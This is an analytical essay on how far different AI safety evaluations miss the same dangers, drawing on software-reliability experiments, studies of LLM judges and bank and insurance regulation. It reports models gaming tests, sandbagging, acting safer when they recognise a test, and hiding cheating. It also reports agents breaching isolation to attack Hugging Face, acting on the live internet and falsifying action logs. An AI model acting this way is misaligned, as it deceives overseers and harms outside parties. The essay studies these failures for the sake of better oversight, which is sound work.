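Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that chance is 10%, and the single technique is ten times safer. Dung and Mai analyze techniques for making AI systems safe and exclude evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to evaluations.

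In the example with four developers, two ordinary methods together miss 1% of the time if their blind spots are independent, and 3.7% of the time if the correlation is 0.3. A single method with a 2% miss rate would be worse than the independent pair but better than the correlated one. It would also cause fewer false alarms than either pair if its false-alarm rate were the same as that of each ordinary method. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore do better to improve its best method than to pay for a second one.

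Software engineers have argued for decades about a similar question, whether several ordinary versions of a program working together are a better investment than one excellent version. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) examined this using data from an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions to the same specification and researchers ran a million tests on each. On average, a single version failed about 698 times per million tests. Groups of three that decided by majority vote failed about 37 times per million, or about one-nineteenth as often. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

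A good single version could fail less often than the average group. Among the best 15 versions, the average failure rate was 31 per million. But choosing a good version requires knowing which ones are good, and the researchers needed a million tests to find out. A regulator can't test an evaluation method on a million dangerous AI systems. If it doesn't know which of its methods is best, using several protects it against choosing a bad one.

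It is also hard to predict whether diversity will become more or less useful as methods improve. In the experiment with 27 versions, groups of three generally had a larger advantage when Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs. In a second experiment, with 20 versions, the advantage tended to be smaller when the individual programs were more reliable. Neither experiment was designed to study this question. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain diversity is worth its cost without measuring how much the failures overlap.

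## Do different AI safety evaluations make different mistakes?

Different AI safety evaluations probably make different mistakes, but they also share several causes of error. There are no good measurements of how often two of them miss the same danger. The closest evidence comes from computer programs that different people wrote for the same purpose, and from AI models that grade other models' answers. In both cases, errors overlapped much more than they would have by chance. A second evaluation therefore probably helps less than the independent methods do in the example with four developers, but it can still reveal problems that the first one missed.

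### Programs written separately failed together

The 27 programs that Littlewood and colleagues analysed came from an earlier experiment, described in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and made each program pass 200 tests before accepting it. They then ran a million tests and looked for failures by comparing the programs' outputs with those of an extra program that they trusted.

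The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 cases expected if their failures were independent. (The 126 is calculated from the paper's test statistic.) In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written in different places also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 of the same cases, when their separate failure rates would predict about two if their failures were independent. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers.

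Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. But their original paper warns that the result may not extend to other kinds of program.

### Some dangers may be hard for every method

Programs can fail together even if nobody copies anybody else, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programs are a random sample, the chance that both fail on a random input is

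E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of *θ*, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to safety evaluations. Suppose a fifth of all dangers are hard to detect, and each method misses half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each method then misses 10% of dangers. If the misses were independent, two methods would both miss 1%, but here they both miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. Three methods would all miss 2.5%, compared with 0.1% under independence.

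This assumes that the same dangers are hard for every method to detect, which is reasonable for two virology exams but less so for an exam and an agent task. If the agent task easily detects the dangers that are hard for the exam, and vice versa, each method can miss 10% of dangers without both ever missing the same one. So what makes a danger hard for a test to detect matters more than who wrote the test. Knight and Leveson similarly point out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure in backup systems and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different.

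### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may hide its abilities. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that it may also appear safer and more cooperative than it is. If it did both, a virology exam and a refusal test would both rate a dangerous system as safe, even though they share no questions.

Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos*, puts evaluation awareness at 29% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, citing the system card, the developer's own report on its testing of a model. Anthropic reports in the system card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did.

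A model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore looks for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity as well as in what it says, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Its researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested and watched how behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the same system card, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This suggests that tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests had made it look somewhat safer than it was. But changing a model's internal activity may have side effects, so the experiment can't show exactly how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

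### Models that cheat, and questions that leak

A model can also get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

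The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as success could cause a false alarm about the model's abilities, while counting it as failure could cause a miss, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly.

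The problem affects more than one company and more than one evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI also found that the models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. An evaluator who questioned the model or read its reasoning as a second check could therefore easily have missed the cheating too.

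Leaked test questions can affect several developers at once, because they all train their models on text from the internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the answers to 568 forecasting questions. The models were almost certain about some outcomes, which suggests the answers were in their training data. The researchers repeated the analysis on a clean subset of 414 questions.

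The average correlation between the three models' errors was 0.77 on all the questions and 0.78 after removing those whose answers may have leaked, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Leaks are a problem, but they don't explain why the models make such similar mistakes.

If a safety test's questions leak into a model's training data, the test can miss a danger as well as raise a false alarm. For example, a model trained on the questions from a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests can learn to refuse those requests but not others.

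### Shared prompts, tools and assumptions

Evaluators can underestimate a model's abilities or weaknesses if they don't know how to bring them out. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In one test, OpenAI (2025) took conversations in which people had probed OpenAI's own models for weaknesses and replayed them word for word to Anthropic's. Anthropic's models did well, but OpenAI cautions that they may have weaknesses this test didn't cover. If several evaluators replayed the same conversations to every new model, they would all miss such weaknesses.

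Evaluators can also make the same mistake by testing with the same settings. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to manipulation, Anthropic's models did better with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Two evaluators who tested only that way would both have overestimated how well the models resist manipulation with reasoning switched on.

Shared test software can spread errors too. OpenAI's agents were working on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. Anthropic also lists ExploitGym among the tests in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Any developer that uses the benchmark without removing the impossible tasks will get scores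 that are too low and will probably see more cheating than with a sound test.

An assumption about the threat that several evaluations share may be harder to notice than a faulty task. OpenAI intended the ExploitGym agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents achieved things together they couldn't have achieved alone. An evaluation that runs each agent by itself can't reveal what agents can do together, and neither can a second evaluation that does the same, even if its tasks are completely different.

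### AI judges make many of the same mistakes

Evaluators often use an AI model to grade another model's answers, because people can't read them all. If the AI graders in two safety evaluations make the same mistakes, the evaluations can share errors even when their questions differ.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option may be more tempting than the others or the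 answer key may be wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. Each judge marked an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own answer, so judges overrated less accurate models that made the same mistakes, especially models from the same company. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. In a safety evaluation, a judge that is less accurate on virology than the model it grades might mark a working laboratory procedure as wrong, which would make a dangerous model look safe.

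Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models. They measured how similar each judge was to each model with

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

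Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge, for instance, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

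The judges in both studies relied on their own knowledge. Evaluators can also give judges a marking guide, but the judges may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a different kind of AI judge on work graded with such guides. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The paper doesn't establish why, but part of the reason may be that the human graders who supplied the correct marks disagreed with one another.

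### Adding judges, or changing the company

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that *k* correlated judges are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation. For this panel, that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independence predicts less than one.

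There is only weak evidence that choosing judges from different companies reduces the overlap in their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar result for 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

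Kim and colleagues did find that the company had a small effect. In the set of 71 models, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement more than 5 points higher when one of the two models was a standard deviation more accurate.

On the other hand, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a panel of smaller judges from different families did better than one large judge on several benchmarks. These results are compatible because a panel can correct its members' occasional mistakes and still fail whenever they all make the same mistake.

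All this evidence concerns AI models that answer questions or grade answers, so it can't show how closely the errors of, say, an exam and a human uplift study are related. But it suggests that a regulator shouldn't count two evaluations as independent just because the AI models grading them come from different companies.

### What second evaluators found

OpenAI and Anthropic directly tried using a second evaluator when they tested each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI says the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, so in this case the second evaluator mostly confirmed what the first knew.

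Anthropic's tests added areas that OpenAI hadn't prioritised, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". In its tests for made-up facts, OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI also discovered mistakes by its own automatic grader. In one test, Anthropic's models had seemed easier to manipulate than o3, but the difference disappeared once OpenAI allowed for those mistakes.

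A clearer example comes from AISI. Its *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation on 28 July 2026. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. The evaluation tested whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, but the security team found the problem by watching the network. Another challenge of the same kind might not have revealed it.

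A second evaluator's findings can sometimes make the first's harder to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this, reasoning that OpenAI would probably also catch more worrying faults. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did.

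GPT-5.6 Sol either recognised fewer tests or recognised them and didn't say so. METR saw the model reason a good deal about its test environment, which makes the second explanation plausible. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

### OpenAI's agents, investigated with OpenAI's model

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what can go wrong when an evaluator resembles the system it evaluates. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions to review, most of them extremely long. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. Of the 1,196 records in the largest set OpenAI provided, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol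 and the rest from an unreleased model.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another AI analyst to review the case, it made the error worse by saying that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

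METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but says it can't rule this out. It also believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but people didn't have enough time to read everything.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked why METR hadn't used another developer's model. That would have been worth trying, because it would have removed the risk that a model was giving a misleading account of its own conduct. But given the studies of AI judges, the other developer's model might well have misread some of the same records.

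### Which methods fail for different reasons?

| Method | What could make it miss a danger | How a behavioural test could share the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural test (exam, agent task or red-teaming) | The model recognises the test, or the judge misreads the answer | Another behavioural test has the same weakness |
| Inspection of the model's internals | Researchers don't know which internal pattern to look for | Both use a scenario that never triggers the danger |
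| Study with human users | Too few participants, or models that are soon out of date | Neither participants nor testers know how to bring out the ability |
| Incident data | Nobody notices or reports the incident | An agent falsifies the records that both rely on |

Inspecting a model's internals is the most promising complement to behavioural tests, because it may reveal that a model has recognised a test even if its answers don't. But researchers still have to choose a situation to observe the model in, and they need access that developers can refuse to outsiders.

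Studies with human users fail for different reasons than exams given to models. The 2025 laboratory trial had a small sample and used outdated models, which limits what it can show. Neither problem would affect a virology exam that evaluators rerun on each new model.

Incident data show model behaviour that nobody had designed a test for. Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. But the records may be unreliable. In over 7% of the records METR examined, agents had replaced the command they ran with a different one. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more skilful falsification could deceive both human investigators and AI judges.

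### Why the overlap is hard to measure

Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had a trusted program to supply the right answers. AI evaluators have no comparable way to check whether a model is dangerous. If two methods miss the same danger, the evaluator sees two passes, the same result a safe model would produce.

Suppose that researchers nevertheless managed to collect 30 systems they knew to be dangerous, and tested each with two methods that each miss 10% of dangerous systems. If the misses were independent, the chance that no system would be missed by both methods would be 74%. If the misses had a correlation of 0.3, the chance would still be 32%. Finding no joint misses would therefore be only weak evidence that the methods were independent. To be 95% confident that the two methods together miss less than 1% of dangerous systems, the researchers would need to test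 about 300 such systems and find no joint misses.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. Less critical software is easier to study. In *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, Bishop and van der Meulen used more than six thousand versions written to one specification to measure how likely programs were to fail on each input. There are far fewer advanced AI models, and nobody knows for certain which of them are dangerous.

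Even a reliable correlation between each pair of methods wouldn't be enough. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports a proof that such correlations can't determine how often *all* the judges on a panel are wrong together. The following example shows why, using three methods and four equally common dangers. A cross marks a miss.

| | Case 1: method A | B | C | Case 2: method A | B | C |
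| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger 1 | | | | ✗ | | |
| Danger 2 | ✗ | ✗ | | | ✗ | |
| Danger 3 | ✗ | | ✗ | | | ✗ |
| Danger 4 | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

In both cases, each method misses half the dangers, and any two methods miss a quarter of them in common, as they would if their misses were independent. But the three methods together catch every danger in the first case, while all three miss danger 4 in the second. A regulator that knew only the correlations between pairs of methods couldn't tell the two cases apart.

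Insurers can use past claims to correct their models, at least for common losses. AI has only the beginnings of such a record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. A log would help show which evaluations miss frequent problems such as cheating or escaping from a test environment. It would help much less with engineered viruses, where a single loss could be catastrophic, and it would omit any incidents that nobody noticed.

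Researchers could learn more by planting a problem in a model. AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Researchers could secretly instruct a model to hide an ability, give the model to several evaluators and record which methods uncover the ability. Repeating this with many models and abilities would give a direct estimate of how often the methods miss the same problem, though planted problems may be easier to find than real ones.

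## What have financial and insurance regulators learned from approving one method or several?

Approving several methods is risky when the regulated firms choose or run them. The best evidence comes from banks, whose approved models gave lower estimates of risk when the estimates determined how much capital the bank needed. The banks used different models but all had the same reason to want low estimates. A single official method is also risky, because firms can learn where it is too lenient and take more risk there. Regulators have worried about this for years but have measured it much less.

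### Two estimates for the same borrower

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets capital standards that countries write into law. Under these standards, each loan gets a risk weight. If a €100 million loan has a weight of 50%, it counts as €50 million of risk-weighted assets, and a bank that must hold capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets needs €4 million for it.

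Germany adopted the second version of the standards, Basel II, in 2007. Banks could then choose between a standard approach, in which their own estimates didn't affect the risk weights, and an approach based on internal models. Under the second approach, a bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve the models, and only the largest banks found this approach worth the expense.

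Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to find out how this affected banks' estimates. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates might determine its capital for some loans but not others. Sometimes a company borrowed from two such banks, and only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital, even though both were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year.

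For the same company in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected required capital than when they didn't. For a typical borrower, this reduced required capital by 12.5–17.5%. The loans with the lower estimates were no safer, since their losses and interest rates were similar to or higher than those on the other loans. The banks apparently charged borrowers for risks that their reported estimates left out.

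Banks understated their estimates most where they had the most to gain. Banks short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks, even for the same company. The gap was also larger for companies that looked safe, because under the formula a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital most when the estimate is already low. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the reported estimates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

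This doesn't prove that anybody falsified an estimate. When an existing loan moved from the standard approach to the bank's model, its estimate did not change significantly. The problem was worse for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. The inference about the banks' motive is persuasive, but only the understatement was measured.

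The problem arose despite the variety of models. Many banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters between them. In the example with four AI developers, using several methods helped because the methods' blind spots were independent. But if every firm benefits from a low estimate, their models can all be wrong in the same direction, even if the firms don't copy each other.

The banks that used internal models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed on the standard approach, so more of the market came to depend on the understated estimates.

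### When fifteen banks rate the same loan

In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied large loans that several banks had made jointly. Fifteen banks reported estimates on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, and the study compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The estimated chance of default differed by up to one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%. The pattern remained after accounting for lasting differences between banks, so it did not arise only because some banks are always more optimistic. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against.

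The comparison is rougher than the German one. On average, only 2.4 of the fifteen banks reported an estimate for a given loan, so the median often rested on two or three estimates. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their models did not yet determine their capital.

An earlier study found less bias in these estimates. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks disagreed substantially about the chance of default, but only a few were consistently above or below the median. More of them differed consistently in how much they expected to lose if a borrower did default, and this significantly affected their required capital.

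Neither study could detect a bias that all the banks shared. If every bank halved its estimates, each would still be close to the median. The German study could detect a shared bias because it also compared the estimates with what happened to the borrowers. A regulator that checks methods only against one another would also miss a bias that all the methods share.

Plosser and Santos also warn that formal comparisons could lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. Supervisors who compare insurers' models under Solvency II face the same problem.

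### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to limit how much capital a bank could save by using its own models. Once the limit applies in full,

risk-weighted assets = the larger of *M* and 0.725 × *S*,

where *M* is the result using the bank's approved models and *S* is the result using only standard approaches. This limit is called the output floor. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. If its models give €80 billion, the floor has no effect.

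The supervisor can apply the floor without finding out which model is wrong, but the floor can leave a large error uncorrected. The German figures imply that banks needed about €46 billion of capital for the loans under their own models, when accurate estimates would have required about €80 billion. If the standard approach had also given €80 billion, and the banks were treated as one, a floor of 72.5% would have raised the requirement to €58 billion, closing a little over a third of the gap.

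The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. In the German example, a 55% floor would have been €44 billion, too low to make a difference. The UK plans to start its own phase-in in January 2027.

The United States already has a stricter limit for its largest banks. Those that use internal models must also meet the full requirement under the standard approach, which amounts to a floor of 100%. In 2023, American regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for credit risk, but they set out to revise the proposal after banks strongly opposed it.

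### Does a common formula push banks into the same risks?

Some investors think regulators have restricted internal models too much. In *Embrace internal model diversity*, Bak and van Drooge (2024) argue that banks that all measure risk the same way will overlook the same risks. Both work for PGGM, a Dutch pension investor that shares the credit risk of banks' loans. PGGM relies on banks' own risk measurement to price these risk-sharing deals, so it has an interest in banks keeping their models.

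The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally sceptical of regulation, makes the related argument that if a few models dominate, firms may buy similar assets and then have to sell them at the same time, which drives prices down further. As an example of a bad official risk weight, it cites Greek government debt, which Basel II let regulators weight at zero despite Greece's long history of default. A bank could therefore hold Greek bonds without any capital against them. In 2012 private bondholders had to accept a cut of more than half in the bonds' face value.

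The argument has force even if banks keep their internal models. Suppose a bank is at the output floor and is choosing between two loans with the same standard weight. Its own model rates the first loan as much safer, but both require the same capital, so the bank has a reason to make the riskier loan if it pays more interest. Other banks at the floor have the same incentive.

However, Bak and van Drooge don't measure how much more alike banks become under standard weights. They also assume that internal models would give banks usefully different views of risk. The German evidence suggests that when capital requirements depend on the models, some of those different views share a bias.

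### Picking the best of several ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a bond is to default. Regulators have approved certain agencies' ratings for use in capital rules and in limits on what funds may buy. Under this menu rule, the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and can choose the agency.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed mathematically how this can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. In its model, an issuer sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable. Each agency's rating is right on average, but the published one is too high on average because the issuer picks the highest.

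The bias grows with the disagreement between agencies. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best of two ratings is too high by 0.56*σ* on average, the best of three by 0.85*σ* and the best of four by 1.03*σ*. If *σ* is a quarter of a grade for a simple corporate bond, choosing the best of three ratings inflates the result by about a fifth of a grade, too little to justify the effort. For a complicated bundle of mortgages, *σ* might be two grades, and the same choice would inflate the rating by 1.7 grades.

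Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that more complex assets make shopping for ratings more attractive, and that more competition among agencies makes the bias worse. An issuer would gain nothing by shopping if all the agencies made the same mistakes. Methods with independent errors are more effective when used together, but they also make it more profitable to pick one favourable result.

Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how often issuers shopped for ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as the agency Fitch took market share from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. This fits the idea that competition makes ratings more lenient, but the agencies may have softened their own standards, rather than issuers selecting among honest ratings.

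Basel's standard approach includes a partial remedy. A bank that uses two ratings of the same borrower must apply the less favourable one. With three or more, it must apply the second most favourable. If there are three independent ratings, that is the middle one, so the bias disappears. With four, it is too high by 0.30*σ* on average. But the rule can't correct for an unfavourable rating that the issuer never published.

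The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform of 2010, went further and told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules.

Requiring everyone to use the same ratings would not stop firms from exploiting them either. Santos (2018) and his co-authors found that banks with less capital chose loans whose value was more closely tied to the wider economy. In their model, a rule based on ratings encourages this because two loans can have the same rating, and so need the same capital, although one is much more likely to lose value in a recession. That loan pays more interest. If many banks choose such loans, their losses will come at the same time.

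### Several hurricane models, but no private adjustments

After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, Florida created a commission to review the models that insurers use to justify their prices. Its members include actuaries, engineers and meteorologists. The commission checks each model against published standards, and a team of specialists visits the company that built it to examine details the company wants to keep secret. The commission has accepted models from several private vendors and a public one that Florida universities built with state money.

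An accepted model has to meet the standards but doesn't have to agree with the other accepted models. Florida law lets an insurer base its prices on one accepted model or on a straight or weighted average of two or more. The insurer can't modify an accepted model's results, whereas insurers in Bermuda routinely add a percentage to their models' results.

Suppose three accepted models estimate a house's average annual hurricane loss at $1,000, $1,300 and $1,600. An insurer that wants to charge as much as possible would choose the $1,600 estimate. A straight average would be $1,300, but an average that puts 90% of the weight on the highest estimate and 5% on each of the others would be $1,555. Allowing averages therefore does little to stop an insurer from shopping for a high estimate if the insurer sets the weights.

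In this case, shopping raises the estimate of risk, because a higher estimate justifies a higher price. An insurer calculating its capital would prefer $1,000. A regulator can try to prevent firms from using different estimates for different purposes. Under Solvency II, an insurer must run its business using the same model that determines its capital. Basel II had a similar requirement for banks, but German banks still charged interest that reflected risks missing from their reported estimates.

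Florida's best protection may be the public model, which the state's insurance regulator can use to check an insurer's figures without relying on models the insurer chose. However, the public model may share some of those models' errors.

California took longer to accept catastrophe models for wildfire. Until the end of 2024, insurers had to base the wildfire part of their prices on average losses over at least 20 years, a method that responds slowly if the danger is growing. In 2025 the state completed its first reviews of wildfire models, from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. Insurers can now choose among these models instead of having to use the one prescribed method, but any insurer that uses a model in its prices must also commit to covering more homes in high-risk areas.

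Insurers in both states have a clear incentive to choose models for their results, but this doesn't show that they do so. To find out, researchers would need to run all the accepted models on each insurer's houses and check whether the insurer had chosen the model with the highest estimate more often than chance would predict.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models partly secret

Each year the Federal Reserve tests whether large American banks could survive a severe recession. It invents a scenario, such as a sharp rise in unemployment, and uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and income. Since 2020, the results have helped set a bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 13% to 10% in the test and its planned dividends for a year come to 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%.

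Under this single-method rule, the regulator runs the test, so banks can't choose a lenient model. The largest banks must also run their own stress tests, which gives supervisors a second set of results.

For years the central bank described its models only in part. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2017) gives three reasons not to publish everything:

- Banks could rearrange their businesses to do better on the test without becoming any safer.
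- They might all buy the assets that the models treat favourably, and then suffer losses together.
- They might copy the official models instead of developing their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which they miss risks particular to their own business.

The first two problems can arise even if banks keep good models of their own. A bank may know that an asset is riskier than it appears in the official model and buy it for that reason. The third problem is more like the complaint about Solvency II, except that the banks would be copying a regulator instead of sharing a vendor.

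The central bank also saw advantages in disclosure, since academics and other outsiders could find mistakes. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) finalized a compromise. The Fed would publish important equations, estimated loss rates for groups of loans, and invented loan portfolios with the losses its models predicted for them. Outsiders could run their own models on these portfolios and compare the results, but they would not have enough information to reproduce the test.

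One commenter on the plan pointed to an earlier, fully public test. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) used it to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the US government took over in 2008. The commenter said full disclosure had made the test ineffective, but *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) puts more weight on other faults. OFHEO never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force, and its house-price scenario was too mild. Disclosure may have contributed if it made the model harder to change, but the case isn't clear evidence that the companies gamed a published test.

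### Publishing the models

Banks disliked being judged by stress-test models they couldn't examine, and their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reports that the Fed agreed in May 2025 to disclose the models fully while the parties paused the case. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the tests had suffered from limited transparency, "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), which quotes Bowman, belongs to the American Bankers Association, one of the groups that sued.

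The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to publish full documentation of its stress test models every year, invite comments on important changes to them, and release each year's scenario in advance. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Sullivan Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025), the draft scenario would appear by 15 October and the final one by 15 February.

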